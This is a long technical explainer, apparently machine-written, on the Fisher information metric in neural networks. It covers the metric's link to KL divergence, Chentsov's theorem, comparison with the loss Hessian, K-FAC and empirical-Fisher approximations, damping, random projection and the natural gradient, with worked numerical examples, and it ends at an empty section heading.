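# What information geometry contributes to understanding neural network behaviour

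## What does the Fisher information metric measure in a neural network?

Information geometry is the branch of mathematics that treats a family of probability distributions as a space with distances. Each point is a distribution, and two points are close when they produce similar samples. In the 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced a measure of how much a set of observations reveals about an unknown parameter. C. R. Rao used it to define a distance between distributions in 1945, and Shun-ichi Amari applied the resulting geometry to training neural networks in the 1990s.

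Information geometry applies to neural networks because most of them output probabilities. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. An image classifier does the same for a list of labels. A model's behaviour here means the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, given its inputs. Engineers can change these probabilities only indirectly, by editing the parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that training adjusts, or the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at its intermediate layers for a given input. Of two edits of the same numerical size, one may leave every output unchanged while the other ruins the model. The Fisher information metric measures the size of a small edit only by how far it moves the output probabilities. Much of the interest for AI safety is in whether such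 calculations on a model's internals can predict what the model will do.

### The Fisher matrix and the KL divergence

Here θ is the list of parameters, x is an input, and p(y | x, θ) is the probability the network gives to output y. In most networks, the last layer produces a real number, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

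The score, s, is the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to θ. It has one entry per parameter, equal to the rate at which the log-probability of y rises as that parameter rises. If y comes from the model's own distribution, the score averages to zero, because the probabilities sum to one whatever θ is and a gain for some outputs is a loss for others. The Fisher matrix is the covariance of the score:

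F = E[s sᵀ]

The Fisher information metric is an average over outputs y drawn from the model's own probabilities and over a chosen set of inputs x. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) sets out this definition for neural networks. The term "empirical Fisher" has two meanings, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains. Statisticians use it for the matrix averaged over a finite set of inputs, which machine-learning researchers simply call the Fisher. Machine-learning researchers use it for a generally different matrix, which uses the training labels instead of outputs drawn from the model.

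The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The divergence KL(p‖q) is the average log-probability lost by predicting with q instead of p when the outcomes come from p. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and it usually differs from KL(q‖p).

A short calculation connects the two quantities. Change the parameters by a small vector d and expand the new log-probability to second order:

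log p(y | θ+d) ≈ log p(y | θ) + sᵀd + ½ dᵀAd

Here A is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(y | θ). The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is the average of the old log-probability minus the new, so it is about −E[s]ᵀd − ½ dᵀE[A]d. The first term vanishes, since the score averages to zero. For the other term, differentiate the identity Σ p(y)s = 0 once more. The result is Σ p(y)(s sᵀ + A) = 0, and therefore E[A] = −F. What remains is

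KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ+d) ≈ ½ dᵀFd

with an error of third order in d. Martens notes that the divergence taken in the opposite direction has the same second-order term, so the asymmetry of KL disappears for small steps. This is what allows F to define a length, √(dᵀFd), and the Fisher metric is the rule that assigns this length to each small change. The mathematics is secure: *GIF* (2026) contains a version of the relation for the inputs of a language model, with a proof checked by computer in the Lean 4 system.

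### A worked example with three outcomes

Suppose a model gives its three possible outputs the probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and we treat the three logits as the parameters. The Fisher matrix is then diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of the Fisher matrix are (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) and (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09).

If the first logit rises by 0.1, only the top-left entry matters, and the predicted divergence is ½ × 0.1² × 0.21 = 0.00105 nats. The probabilities become about 0.721, 0.186 and 0.093, and the exact divergence is 0.00104 nats.

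If the model is instead nearly certain, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same step in the same logit moves the output about a tenth as much, because the relevant entry of the Fisher matrix drops from 0.21 to 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. When a softmax is this confident, raising its largest logit further changes the output very little.

| Starting probabilities | Change to the logits | Predicted KL (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
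|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | first logit +0.1 | 0.00105 | 0.00104 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | first logit +0.1 | 0.000098 | 0.000095 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | all three logits +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | first logit +2 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The third row reflects a property of every softmax. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the Fisher matrix gives that direction zero length. For any change d to the logits, dᵀFd is the variance of d's entries, with each output weighted by its probability. A large push on the logit of a token with almost no probability therefore barely changes the output probabilities, unless the push is large enough to make that token likely.

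### Why this metric and not another

Other rules could turn a change in probabilities into a length, most obviously the Euclidean rule, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual argument for the Fisher metric is a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov (also spelled Čencov). *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* (2012) ranks this theorem as the strongest of several motivations for the metric.

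The theorem concerns what happens when somebody splits outcomes at random. Suppose that whenever outcome 1 occurs, a fair coin decides whether to record it as 1a or 1b. Outcome 2 becomes 2a with probability one third and 2b with probability two thirds, and outcome 3 stays as it is. There are now five outcomes in place of three, but the coin knows nothing of the model's parameters, so the new records carry exactly as much information about them as the old. A sensible measure of change ought to come out the same before and after. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, give the precise statement. Take any family of Riemannian metrics (smoothly varying rules for small lengths and angles), one for each number of outcomes from two upwards, and require that no splitting of this kind alters a length. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that a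 small change u in the probabilities has squared length

C Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ

and with C = 1 this is the Fisher metric, written in probabilities instead of logits. It is easy to check on the coin. Splitting outcome 1 in half replaces u₁²/p₁ by two terms of (u₁/2)²/(p₁/2), which add up to u₁²/p₁ again. The Euclidean term u₁² would shrink to half its value, even though nothing about the model had changed.

Cruder processing of the outcomes, such as merging several tokens into one category, never increases Fisher lengths. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves this and shows that, on finite sets of outcomes, the Fisher metric is the only quadratic measure with this property, up to a constant factor.

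The Fisher metric is unique only up to a constant C, which sets the units of length. Until C is fixed, as it is in the KL relation, only ratios of lengths are meaningful. The uniqueness also depends on requiring consistency across models with every number of outcomes. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, points out that later, more general versions of the theorem do not rule out some other natural metric on one particular model. He rules this out for exponential families, a class that includes softmax outputs with freely varying logits. His proof requires consistency under repeated independent sampling and under the family's own summary statistics, plus a mild regularity condition.

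The theorem also does not single out the KL divergence. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) shows that the Hellinger divergence, which compares square roots of probabilities, has the same second-order form up to scale, so the choice between them matters only for larger changes. Because the theorem is about probability distributions, it does not favor any particular coordinates for the weights or activations. It also gives no reason to think that a step with a large Fisher length is important to the people who use the model.

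### Distances between outputs that are far apart

To compare two distributions that are not close neighbours, one adds up small Fisher lengths along a path between them. The length of the shortest path is the Fisher–Rao distance. For a finite list of outcomes there is a neat way to find it. Replace each probability by its square root, rᵢ = √pᵢ. Since the probabilities sum to one, so do the squares of the rᵢ, which puts every distribution on the surface of a sphere of radius one. A small change dpᵢ becomes drᵢ = dpᵢ/(2√pᵢ), and hence

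Σ dpᵢ²/pᵢ = 4 Σ drᵢ²

So the Fisher length of a small step is twice its ordinary length on the sphere. The shortest path between two unit vectors on the sphere is an arc of a great circle, and its length equals the angle between them. The Fisher–Rao distance between p and q is therefore 2 arccos Σ√(pᵢqᵢ).

The distance between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is 0.88. The largest possible distance is π, about 3.14, which occurs when no outcome has positive probability under both distributions. The KL divergence is infinite in that case. For the small step in the worked example, the formula gives 0.0454, while √(dᵀFd) gives 0.0458. In a real network, the arc may pass through distributions that no setting of the parameters can produce, so the shortest path that stays within the model can be longer than the arc.

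### From outputs back to weights and activations

The logits of the worked example are the last stop before the output. Weights and activations sit further back, and the chain rule covers the distance. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to whatever is being changed, and let H = diag(p) − ppᵀ. A small change d shifts the logits by about Jd, and substituting this into the KL relation gives

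KL ≈ ½ (Jd)ᵀH(Jd) = ½ dᵀ(JᵀHJ)d

The matrix JᵀHJ defines the pullback metric, so called because it carries the metric on the outputs back to an earlier stage of the computation.

For weights, the Fisher matrix F is the average of JᵀHJ over inputs. The score for output y is Jᵀ(e_y − p), where e_y is the vector with a one in position y and zeros elsewhere. H is the covariance of e_y under the model's probabilities, so the covariance of the score for each input is JᵀHJ. For activations, J runs from the chosen layer to the logits, and there is usually one input at a time. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the relation for the intermediate layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) goes back further, to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens.

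Researchers avoid writing these matrices out in full for large models. Cavanagh and colleagues consider models of current size, where the Jacobian J from prompt to logits has more than a billion entries for a single prompt, so they never form it. One pass of automatic differentiation yields Jd for a given direction d, and the variance rule from the worked example then gives the squared Fisher length of d. Inverting the Fisher matrix for all the weights at once is much harder, so researchers use approximations such as K-FAC, which stores each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices.

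The Fisher length of a step between activations does not depend on the coordinates used to represent them. Suppose an engineer doubles every activation at some layer and halves the weights that read them. The outputs stay the same, but every Euclidean distance between activations doubles. The Jacobian J halves, so JᵀHJ falls to a quarter of its previous value. A step that is twice as long in the new coordinates therefore has the same Fisher length as before. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) gives the general rule for any invertible linear change of coordinates.

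He also tested the prediction on 11 language models with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. He nudged activations at a quarter, a half and three quarters of each model's depth, and compared the measured KL divergence with ½ dᵀ(JᵀHJ)d, which he computed beforehand without fitting any constants. Over 99 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula therefore works well in trained transformers when the steps are small enough.

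### How it differs from the Hessian of the loss

Much of the research on trained networks concerns the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, fully describes this curvature. People often use the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, and the two are related but not the same.

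For one training example with correct answer y, the usual loss is −log p(y). Differentiating it twice through the network produces two terms:

Hessian = JᵀHJ + Σⱼ (p − e_y)ⱼ ∇²zⱼ

where zⱼ is the j-th logit and ∇²zⱼ its own matrix of second derivatives. The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits, and the second from the curvature of the network itself, weighted by the prediction error p − e_y. Keeping the first term alone gives the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. Martens shows that for softmax outputs this coincides with the Fisher matrix, because the second derivatives of −log p(y) with respect to the logits are diag(p) − ppᵀ whichever answer is correct. The equality does require counting the softmax as part of the loss. If one counts it as part of the network, as programmers often do, the Gauss–Newton matrix comes out slightly different.

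A toy network shows the term of the Hessian that the Fisher matrix omits. It has two weights, a and b, and logits ab + log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1. At a = b = 0, its probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The derivatives of ab are b and a, which are both zero here, so the Jacobian and the Fisher matrix are zero, and small changes to the weights leave the probabilities unchanged to first order. The Hessian of the loss still has a nonzero off-diagonal entry. If the first answer is correct, the entry is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and raising a and b together lowers the loss. If another answer is correct, the entry is +0.7, and the same change raises the loss. The two entries average to zero when weighted by the model's own probabilities for the two cases, 0.7 and 0.3.

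Martens describes the Fisher matrix as the expected Hessian when the labels are generated by the model's own predictions, whereas the true Hessian uses the labels in the data. The Fisher matrix therefore never has negative curvature in any direction, while the Hessian can. The two agree when the prediction errors are zero on every training example, but they can differ considerably before then.

JᵀHJ is the exact Hessian, at zero change, of the KL divergence between the current output and the output after a change. As *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, the divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero, and so is the network-curvature term, which is multiplied by that gradient. The Fisher matrix therefore measures how far the outputs move exactly to second order, but only approximates the curvature of the loss.

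### What the metric leaves out

Fisher length approximates KL divergence well only for small changes. In the last row of the table above, raising a logit by 2 gives a predicted divergence of 0.42 nats, but the true divergence is 0.30 in one direction and 0.19 in the other. Edits that people care about are often that large. Cavanagh and colleagues took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, made 50 versions of each by swapping a single token, and tested how well the metric at the original message ranked the swaps by their effect on the first token of the reply. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, the rank correlation averaged 0.22, about the same as the 0.21 for Euclidean distance. For the older GPT-2-small, the metric averaged 0.35 and Euclidean distance 0.06. When they added up the Fisher length along the straight line from the old token's embedding to the new one, the correlations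 rose to 0.90 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.94 for GPT-2-small.

The geometry is sound, but the metric changes too much along the line for its value at the start to be enough. On GPT-2-small, it is about four times as large near the middle of the line as at the ends. Summing the metric along the line isn't useful for forecasting either, because it requires running the model on the edited message, and a single ordinary run would give the exact answer. Predictions from the starting value can be badly wrong. For example, replacing "you" with "Vous" in "someone stole my card can you shut it down" makes Qwen3 reply entirely in French. This was the most disruptive of the 50 swaps, but the metric at the original message ranked it 26th.

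For weights, the result also depends on which inputs are included in the average. A change that moves the output by 0.5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and does nothing on the rest has an average divergence of 0.00005 nats. If the rare prompt is absent from the sample, the change's measured length is zero. This is awkward for safety work, where the prompts that matter may be unusual. Chentsov's theorem does not help with choosing the inputs. *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization* tried to extend the theorem to models that take inputs, but Montúfar and colleagues found that the transformations used in the extension generally fail to turn one such model into another. Their own three approaches all lead to a weighted sum of Fisher metrics, one per input. Two approaches weight the inputs equally, and the third weights each input by its probability. They conclude that the right approach depends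 on the problem. The choice of inputs can have a sizeable effect. Picozzi computed changes to activations from one set of prompts while trying to leave another set undisturbed, and including the second set in the metric cut the disturbance there by at least half in four models.

The metric does not measure whether a change is good. Since dᵀFd is the same for d and −d, a small step that makes a model more likely to refuse a dangerous request has the same length as the opposite step. Relabelling the outcomes does not change the length either. If "no" and "yep" start with equal probability, moving a little probability from "yes" to "no" has the same length as moving that amount from "yes" to "yep", although the first change reverses the answer and the second barely alters its tone. Picozzi likewise argues that human preferences, written principles or some other form of oversight must determine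 which behaviour should change, and that the metric can then help make that change with little disturbance to the rest.

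## How is the Fisher matrix computed for a large network, and what is lost?

The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. A single 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, an ordinary size in a language model, has 16.8 million parameters. Its block of the Fisher matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up more than a petabyte at four bytes each. Inverting a matrix with n rows takes roughly n³ operations, which is about 5 × 10²¹ for this block. K-FAC replaces the block with two 4096 by 4096 matrices, which together hold about 34 million numbers.

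### Products without the matrix

Often only the product of F, the average of JᵀHJ, with a vector v is needed. Automatic differentiation gives Jv, multiplying by H takes little computation, and a backward pass then multiplies by Jᵀ. Averaging the results over a set of inputs gives exactly Fv for those inputs, and the whole calculation takes as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

Many applications need F⁻¹v instead. The conjugate gradient method finds it by solving Fu = v, improving a guess for u with one product per step. Martens and Grosse (2015) estimated in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* that a single training update could take hundreds of these products. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) say in *Better Hessians Matter* that iterative solvers for influence functions often need thousands of steps. Every new product also requires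 another pass over the data. The usual solution is to store an approximation of F whose structure makes it easy to invert, which can then be reused.

### Diagonal and block-diagonal approximations

The diagonal approximation keeps one number per parameter, the average squared score, so it can be inverted by taking reciprocals. It discards every interaction between parameters. Suppose a yes/no classifier has the single logit θ₁ + θ₂. Raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, and the full Fisher matrix gives that step zero length. The diagonal approximation gives it the same positive length as raising both parameters by that amount, which does change the output.

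*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) uses eigenvectors and eigenvalues to describe what is lost when only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix F is kept. Eigenvectors are the perpendicular directions along which the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and eigenvalues are the stretch factors. The diagonal is accurate along the parameter axes, but those axes can lie far from the eigenvectors, and the largest eigenvalue can be much bigger than any diagonal entry.

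A block-diagonal approximation keeps the entries for pairs of weights in the same layer and sets the rest to zero. The discarded entries measure how similarly weight changes in two different layers affect the outputs. In a network without bias terms whose activation function is ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplying one layer's weights by 1.01 and dividing the next layer's by 1.01 leaves every output unchanged. The full Fisher matrix assigns such a small rescaling zero length, but the block-diagonal approximation assigns it a positive length.

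Dropping the entries between layers can lose less from the inverse of the Fisher matrix than from the matrix itself. In a small digit classifier, Martens and Grosse found large entries between layers in the Fisher matrix, but the large entries of its inverse were mostly within layers and between neighbouring ones. An entry of the inverse is small when one weight's gradient adds little to a prediction of another's that already uses all the other weights' gradients, and the best predictors of a weight's gradient are usually in its own layer. A block-diagonal approximation is still too large to store, however, because each block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

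### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC makes the blocks small enough to store. A layer receives an activation vector a and computes Wa. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to Wa. The score for the weight in row i and column j is then gᵢaⱼ, and the Fisher entry for a pair of weights is an average of four numbers multiplied together. Martens and Grosse split the average in two:

E[aⱼaₗ gᵢgₖ] ≈ E[aⱼaₗ] E[gᵢgₖ]

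The first factor is an entry of A, the covariance of the activations (without subtracting the mean), and the second is an entry of G, the covariance of the output gradients. The block becomes the Kronecker product A ⊗ G, in which each entry of A multiplies a full copy of G. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need inverting. Applying this inverse to a gradient V with the same shape as W gives G⁻¹VA⁻¹.

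The split is exact if products of activations are unrelated to products of gradients on the same input. For example, a single weight might have activation 2 and gradient 0 on half the inputs, and activation 0 and gradient 2 on the other half. The true Fisher entry is zero because the activation and gradient are never both nonzero, but K-FAC multiplies the mean squared activation by the mean squared gradient and gives 2 × 2 = 4. If both are 2 on the same half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, the true entry is 8 and K-FAC still gives 4. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions, although it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix in their small classifier. The error would vanish if activations and gradients followed a joint Gaussian distribution.

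EK-FAC corrects part of the error. It keeps the directions given by the eigenvectors of A and G, but replaces each K-FAC eigenvalue with the average squared gradient measured along that direction. With a single weight there is only one direction, so EK-FAC gives the correct 0 and 8 in the two cases above. George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC is never further from the true block than K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. They point out that this does not guarantee a better inverse. EK-FAC still omits interactions between the chosen directions.

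| Method | Numbers stored for a 4096 by 4096 layer | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | interactions with other layers |
| Diagonal | 17 million | all interactions between weights |
| K-FAC | 34 million | interactions with other layers, and the link between activations and gradients on the same input |
| EK-FAC | 50 million | interactions with other layers, and between the Kronecker directions |

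Hong and colleagues measured how much error each simplification adds, using small networks trained on 8 by 8 images of digits. They multiplied training gradients by an approximate inverse Hessian and then by the exact Hessian, and checked how far the result was from the original gradient. In an eight-layer network, going from EK-FAC to K-FAC, which drops the eigenvalue correction, accounted for 60% of the total error after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), 58% after 100 and 41% after 1,000. Dropping the interactions between layers contributed 7 to 13%, and replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher here, contributed less than 4%. Most of the error therefore came from the Kronecker structure, and the eigenvalue correction removed a large part of it with little extra compute. Lower error generally went with better attribution of outputs to training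 examples. The networks were tiny and none was a transformer, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

According to the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), K-FAC remains arguably one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning. Artemev, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* that the popular optimisers Shampoo and Muon use related curvature estimates.

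### True and empirical Fisher

These approximations all average products of gradients, and the result depends on whether the labels come from the model's predictions (the true Fisher matrix) or from the data (what machine-learning researchers call the empirical Fisher).

Suppose a model gives a binary label a probability of 0.99 of being 1, and every observed label is 1. The score with respect to the logit is the label minus the predicted probability. The true Fisher averages the squared score over the model's predicted distribution, in which the label is 1 with probability 0.99 (squared score 0.0001) and 0 with probability 0.01 (squared score 0.9801). The average is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely label 0. The empirical Fisher uses only the observed labels, so its entry is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. For a single example with an observed label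 of 0, the entry would be 0.9801, which is 99 times too large.

Martens had warned that the empirical Fisher is a much less useful measure of curvature than the true Fisher, and Kunstner, Balles and Hennig made the case in detail in 2019 in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. The two matrices agree at the minimum of the loss if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data relative to its capacity. Large networks often fit their training labels almost perfectly, so the gradients and the empirical Fisher shrink towards zero, while the Hessian generally does not. On one small regression problem, multiplying the gradient by the inverse empirical Fisher gave nearly the opposite direction to multiplying it by the inverse true Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues also stress that saving computation, the usual justification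 for the empirical Fisher, is a weak one, because drawing one label per input from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher for the same amount of computation. Martens and Grosse did this in the original K-FAC, but other programmers later re-implemented it with observed labels.

In *Second-Order Muon Done Right*, Che (2026) proves that, measured at the logits, the gap between the two matrices is at most three times the distance between the model's probabilities and the true label probabilities. The gap therefore shrinks as the predictions improve, but the inverses can still differ greatly. In the binary example, the entries differ by only 0.0098, yet their inverses are about 101 and 10,000. Che notes that near a perfect fit, a small absolute error in the matrix can still mean a large error in its inverse, because the true eigenvalues can themselves approach zero.

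### Bounds and an unbiased estimator

*Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2026) gives guaranteed bounds on the Fisher matrix and a way to estimate it with little compute. The bounds start at the logits, where the Fisher matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ. In every direction, the squared length under this matrix is at most the squared length under diag(p), and at least the squared length under the matrix that keeps only its largest eigenvalue. For the earlier example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true entry for the first logit is 0.21, the lower bound is 0.202 and the upper bound is 0.7. At 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the lower bound equals the true value of 0.0196, while the upper bound is 0.98.

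Multiplying by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right, then summing over inputs, gives the same inequalities for the weights. As the model becomes certain of its answers, the error of the lower bound tends to zero, provided the Jacobian stays bounded, but the error of the upper bound generally does not. Sun also shows that the error of the empirical Fisher for each input is at most (1 + Σpᵢ²)σ², where σ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. For any input, some label makes this error at least a certain size, which depends on J's smallest stretch factor.

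The estimator draws a random sign ξ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, for every pair of input x and possible output y. It sums √p(y|x) · log p(y|x) · ξ over all pairs and computes the gradient of the sum with one backward pass, treating the square roots as constants. The square of each gradient entry estimates the matching diagonal entry of F. Squaring produces cross terms between different pairs, but these average to zero because the signs are independent. This leaves the probability-weighted sum of squared scores, which is the true Fisher entry (summed over inputs, not averaged). The standard deviation of the estimate is at most √2 times the true value. With J separate batches, each with its own signs, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√J.

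Sun computed the true diagonal on 8,192 inputs for six combinations of model and task, covering text, images and speech. The new estimator's average relative error was between 0.11 and 0.22, while the empirical Fisher's was between 0.17 and 56.8 at about the same speed. One of the empirical Fisher's worst cases was RoBERTa, a text model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where its error was 53.9 and the new estimator's was 0.16. An estimate based on the lower bound had an error of 0.11 there, but close to 1 for image models with an untrained final layer. Because the measure is an average of ratios, parameters with tiny true entries can dominate it. Sun excluded label sampling, the remedy Kunstner and colleagues recommend, because by his count it needs one backward pass per input. The experiments cover only the diagonal, so they do not show how well the estimator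 recovers interactions between parameters.

### Damping

F usually has no inverse, because some changes to the weights leave every output unchanged. Damping solves this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix and inverting F + λI. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) gives two reasons for the extra term. If training includes weight decay, which adds a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss, F + λI is the natural approximation to the curvature of the penalised loss. The term is also meant to keep an optimiser from taking steps so large that its quadratic approximation of the loss becomes inaccurate.

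Damping also changes the answer. Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue μ, the inverse multiplies by 1/(μ + λ) instead of 1/μ. With λ = 0.01:

| Eigenvalue of F | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 0 | undefined | 100 |

Damping barely changes the multiplier for directions with large eigenvalues, but where the eigenvalue is far below λ, the multiplier depends almost entirely on λ. This includes any direction that affects only prompts missing from the sample, since its eigenvalue is zero. The squared length that goes with the damped matrix is dᵀFd + λ‖d‖², which combines the change in the outputs with the ordinary size of the change in the weights. The second term depends on the coordinates of the weights, so the damped result is no longer independent of reparameterisation. As λ grows, the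 damped inverse approaches the identity divided by λ, and the influence of the Fisher matrix disappears. Hong and colleagues avoided damping by ignoring eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, which replaces the arbitrary choice of λ with an arbitrary cutoff.

K-FAC complicates damping because A ⊗ G + λI is not a single Kronecker product. Martens and Grosse instead add a multiple of the identity to each of A and G. In a layer with one weight, where A = 1, G = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, ordinary damping gives 0.02. Their method, with the balance they recommend between the two factors, gives 0.04. Two programs with the same λ can therefore compute different quantities.

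### Random projection

Random projection compresses the gradients themselves. A random matrix P with m rows turns each gradient g into a list of m numbers, Pg, and turns the Fisher matrix F into the m by m matrix PFPᵀ. Researchers usually justify this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves distances among a fixed set of points. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lemma does not cover what happens when the compressed matrix is inverted.

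The score gᵀF⁻¹g′ compares a training gradient g with a test gradient g′. Without damping, projecting the gradients to m dimensions preserves this score for all gradients in the range of F (the directions F can produce) only if the projection keeps those directions distinct. This requires m to be at least the rank of F, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is typically close to the number of examples, so the compression saves little. If m is smaller than the rank, no guarantee on the relative error is possible.

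With damping, the required m depends on the effective dimension, which is the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over the eigenvalues μ of F. Suppose F has 10 eigenvalues equal to 1 and 10,000 equal to 0.0001. Its rank is 10,010, but its effective dimension is only about 109 at λ = 0.01 and about 5,010 at λ = 0.0001. Damping lowers the required m because the damped score is an easier quantity to compute, in which the 10,000 weak directions count for much less. The required m also grows as 1/ε² for an allowed error ε. In the theorem, this error is relative to the undamped scores of each gradient with itself, which can be far larger than the damped score of interest.

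A test gradient can also have a component whose length under F is zero. This component contributes nothing to the exact score, with or without damping, because the training gradients lie in the range of F. But the projection mixes it with the other directions, which adds a spurious term that Hu and colleagues call leakage. Their bound on leakage shrinks only as 1/√m, so halving the bound takes four times as many rows.

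## What does the natural gradient explain about training?

Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters in many small steps. Plain gradient descent steps against the gradient of the loss, and the learning rate sets the step size. The natural gradient, which Amari introduced in 1998, is the gradient multiplied by the inverse Fisher matrix. Stepping against it lowers the loss as fast as possible for a given small change in the output probabilities.

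### Steepest descent on a KL budget

Let g be the gradient of the loss, and suppose that a step d may move the outputs by ε nats on average. For small steps the loss changes by about gᵀd and the outputs move by about ½dᵀFd, so the problem is to

minimise gᵀd subject to ½dᵀFd = ε

With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the budget, the best step satisfies g + μFd = 0. It is therefore a negative multiple of F⁻¹g, and spending the whole budget fixes the multiple:

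d = −√(2ε / gᵀF⁻¹g) F⁻¹g

If we limit the Euclidean length of d instead of the KL divergence, F becomes the identity and the result is plain gradient descent. Most natural-gradient programs use a fixed learning rate η and take d = −ηF⁻¹g, so the KL divergence varies from step to step.

A second derivation treats F as an approximation to the Hessian and minimises gᵀd + ½dᵀFd. The minimiser is d = −F⁻¹g, which gives the length of the step as well as its direction. This derivation needs the further assumption that F describes the curvature of the loss. Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, note that the quadratic approximation can be accurate near a solution but typically isn't early in training.

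### One probability in two coordinates

Suppose a model with one parameter assigns probability p = 0.01 to a binary label being 1, and the label is 1. The loss is −log p. The parameter could be p itself or the logit z = log[p/(1 − p)], and both describe the same model.

The gradient with respect to the logit z is p − 1 = −0.99. A plain gradient step with learning rate η therefore raises z by 0.99η. Since p changes p(1 − p) = 0.0099 times as fast as z, this raises p by about 0.0098η. The gradient with respect to p is −1/p = −100, so a plain step in p with the same learning rate raises p by 100η. The second step changes p about 10,000 times as much, although only the coordinate differs.

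The Fisher matrix here is a single number, equal to p(1 − p) = 0.0099 in the logit z and 1/[p(1 − p)] ≈ 101 in p. A natural gradient step taken in z raises z by 0.99η/0.0099 = 100η, which raises p by about 0.99η. A step taken in p raises it by 100η/101 ≈ 0.99η, so the two parameterizations give about the same change in p.

The same cancellation happens under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates when F is invertible. If K is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, the gradient becomes Kᵀg and the Fisher matrix becomes KᵀFK. The natural gradient in the new coordinates is then K⁻¹F⁻¹g, and multiplying by K to return to the old coordinates gives F⁻¹g again.

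The agreement is exact only for infinitesimal steps. The table shows the value of p after one step from 0.01.

| Learning rate | Plain, in the logit | Plain, in p | Natural, in the logit | Natural, in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01001 | 0.11 | 0.01104 | 0.01099 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 1.01 (impossible) | 0.0267 | 0.0199 |
| 0.1 | 0.0110 | 10.01 (impossible) | 0.9955 | 0.109 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, a natural gradient step in the logit z makes the model almost certain of the label, while a step in the probability p leaves it at 11%. The results differ because p is a nonlinear function of z. Even at a learning rate of 0.01, where the predicted KL divergence is 0.00495 nats in both coordinates, the true values are 0.0070 for the logit and 0.0031 for p. Real training uses finite steps and damping, so it is only partly invariant to the choice of coordinates.

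### Policies, trust regions and KL penalties

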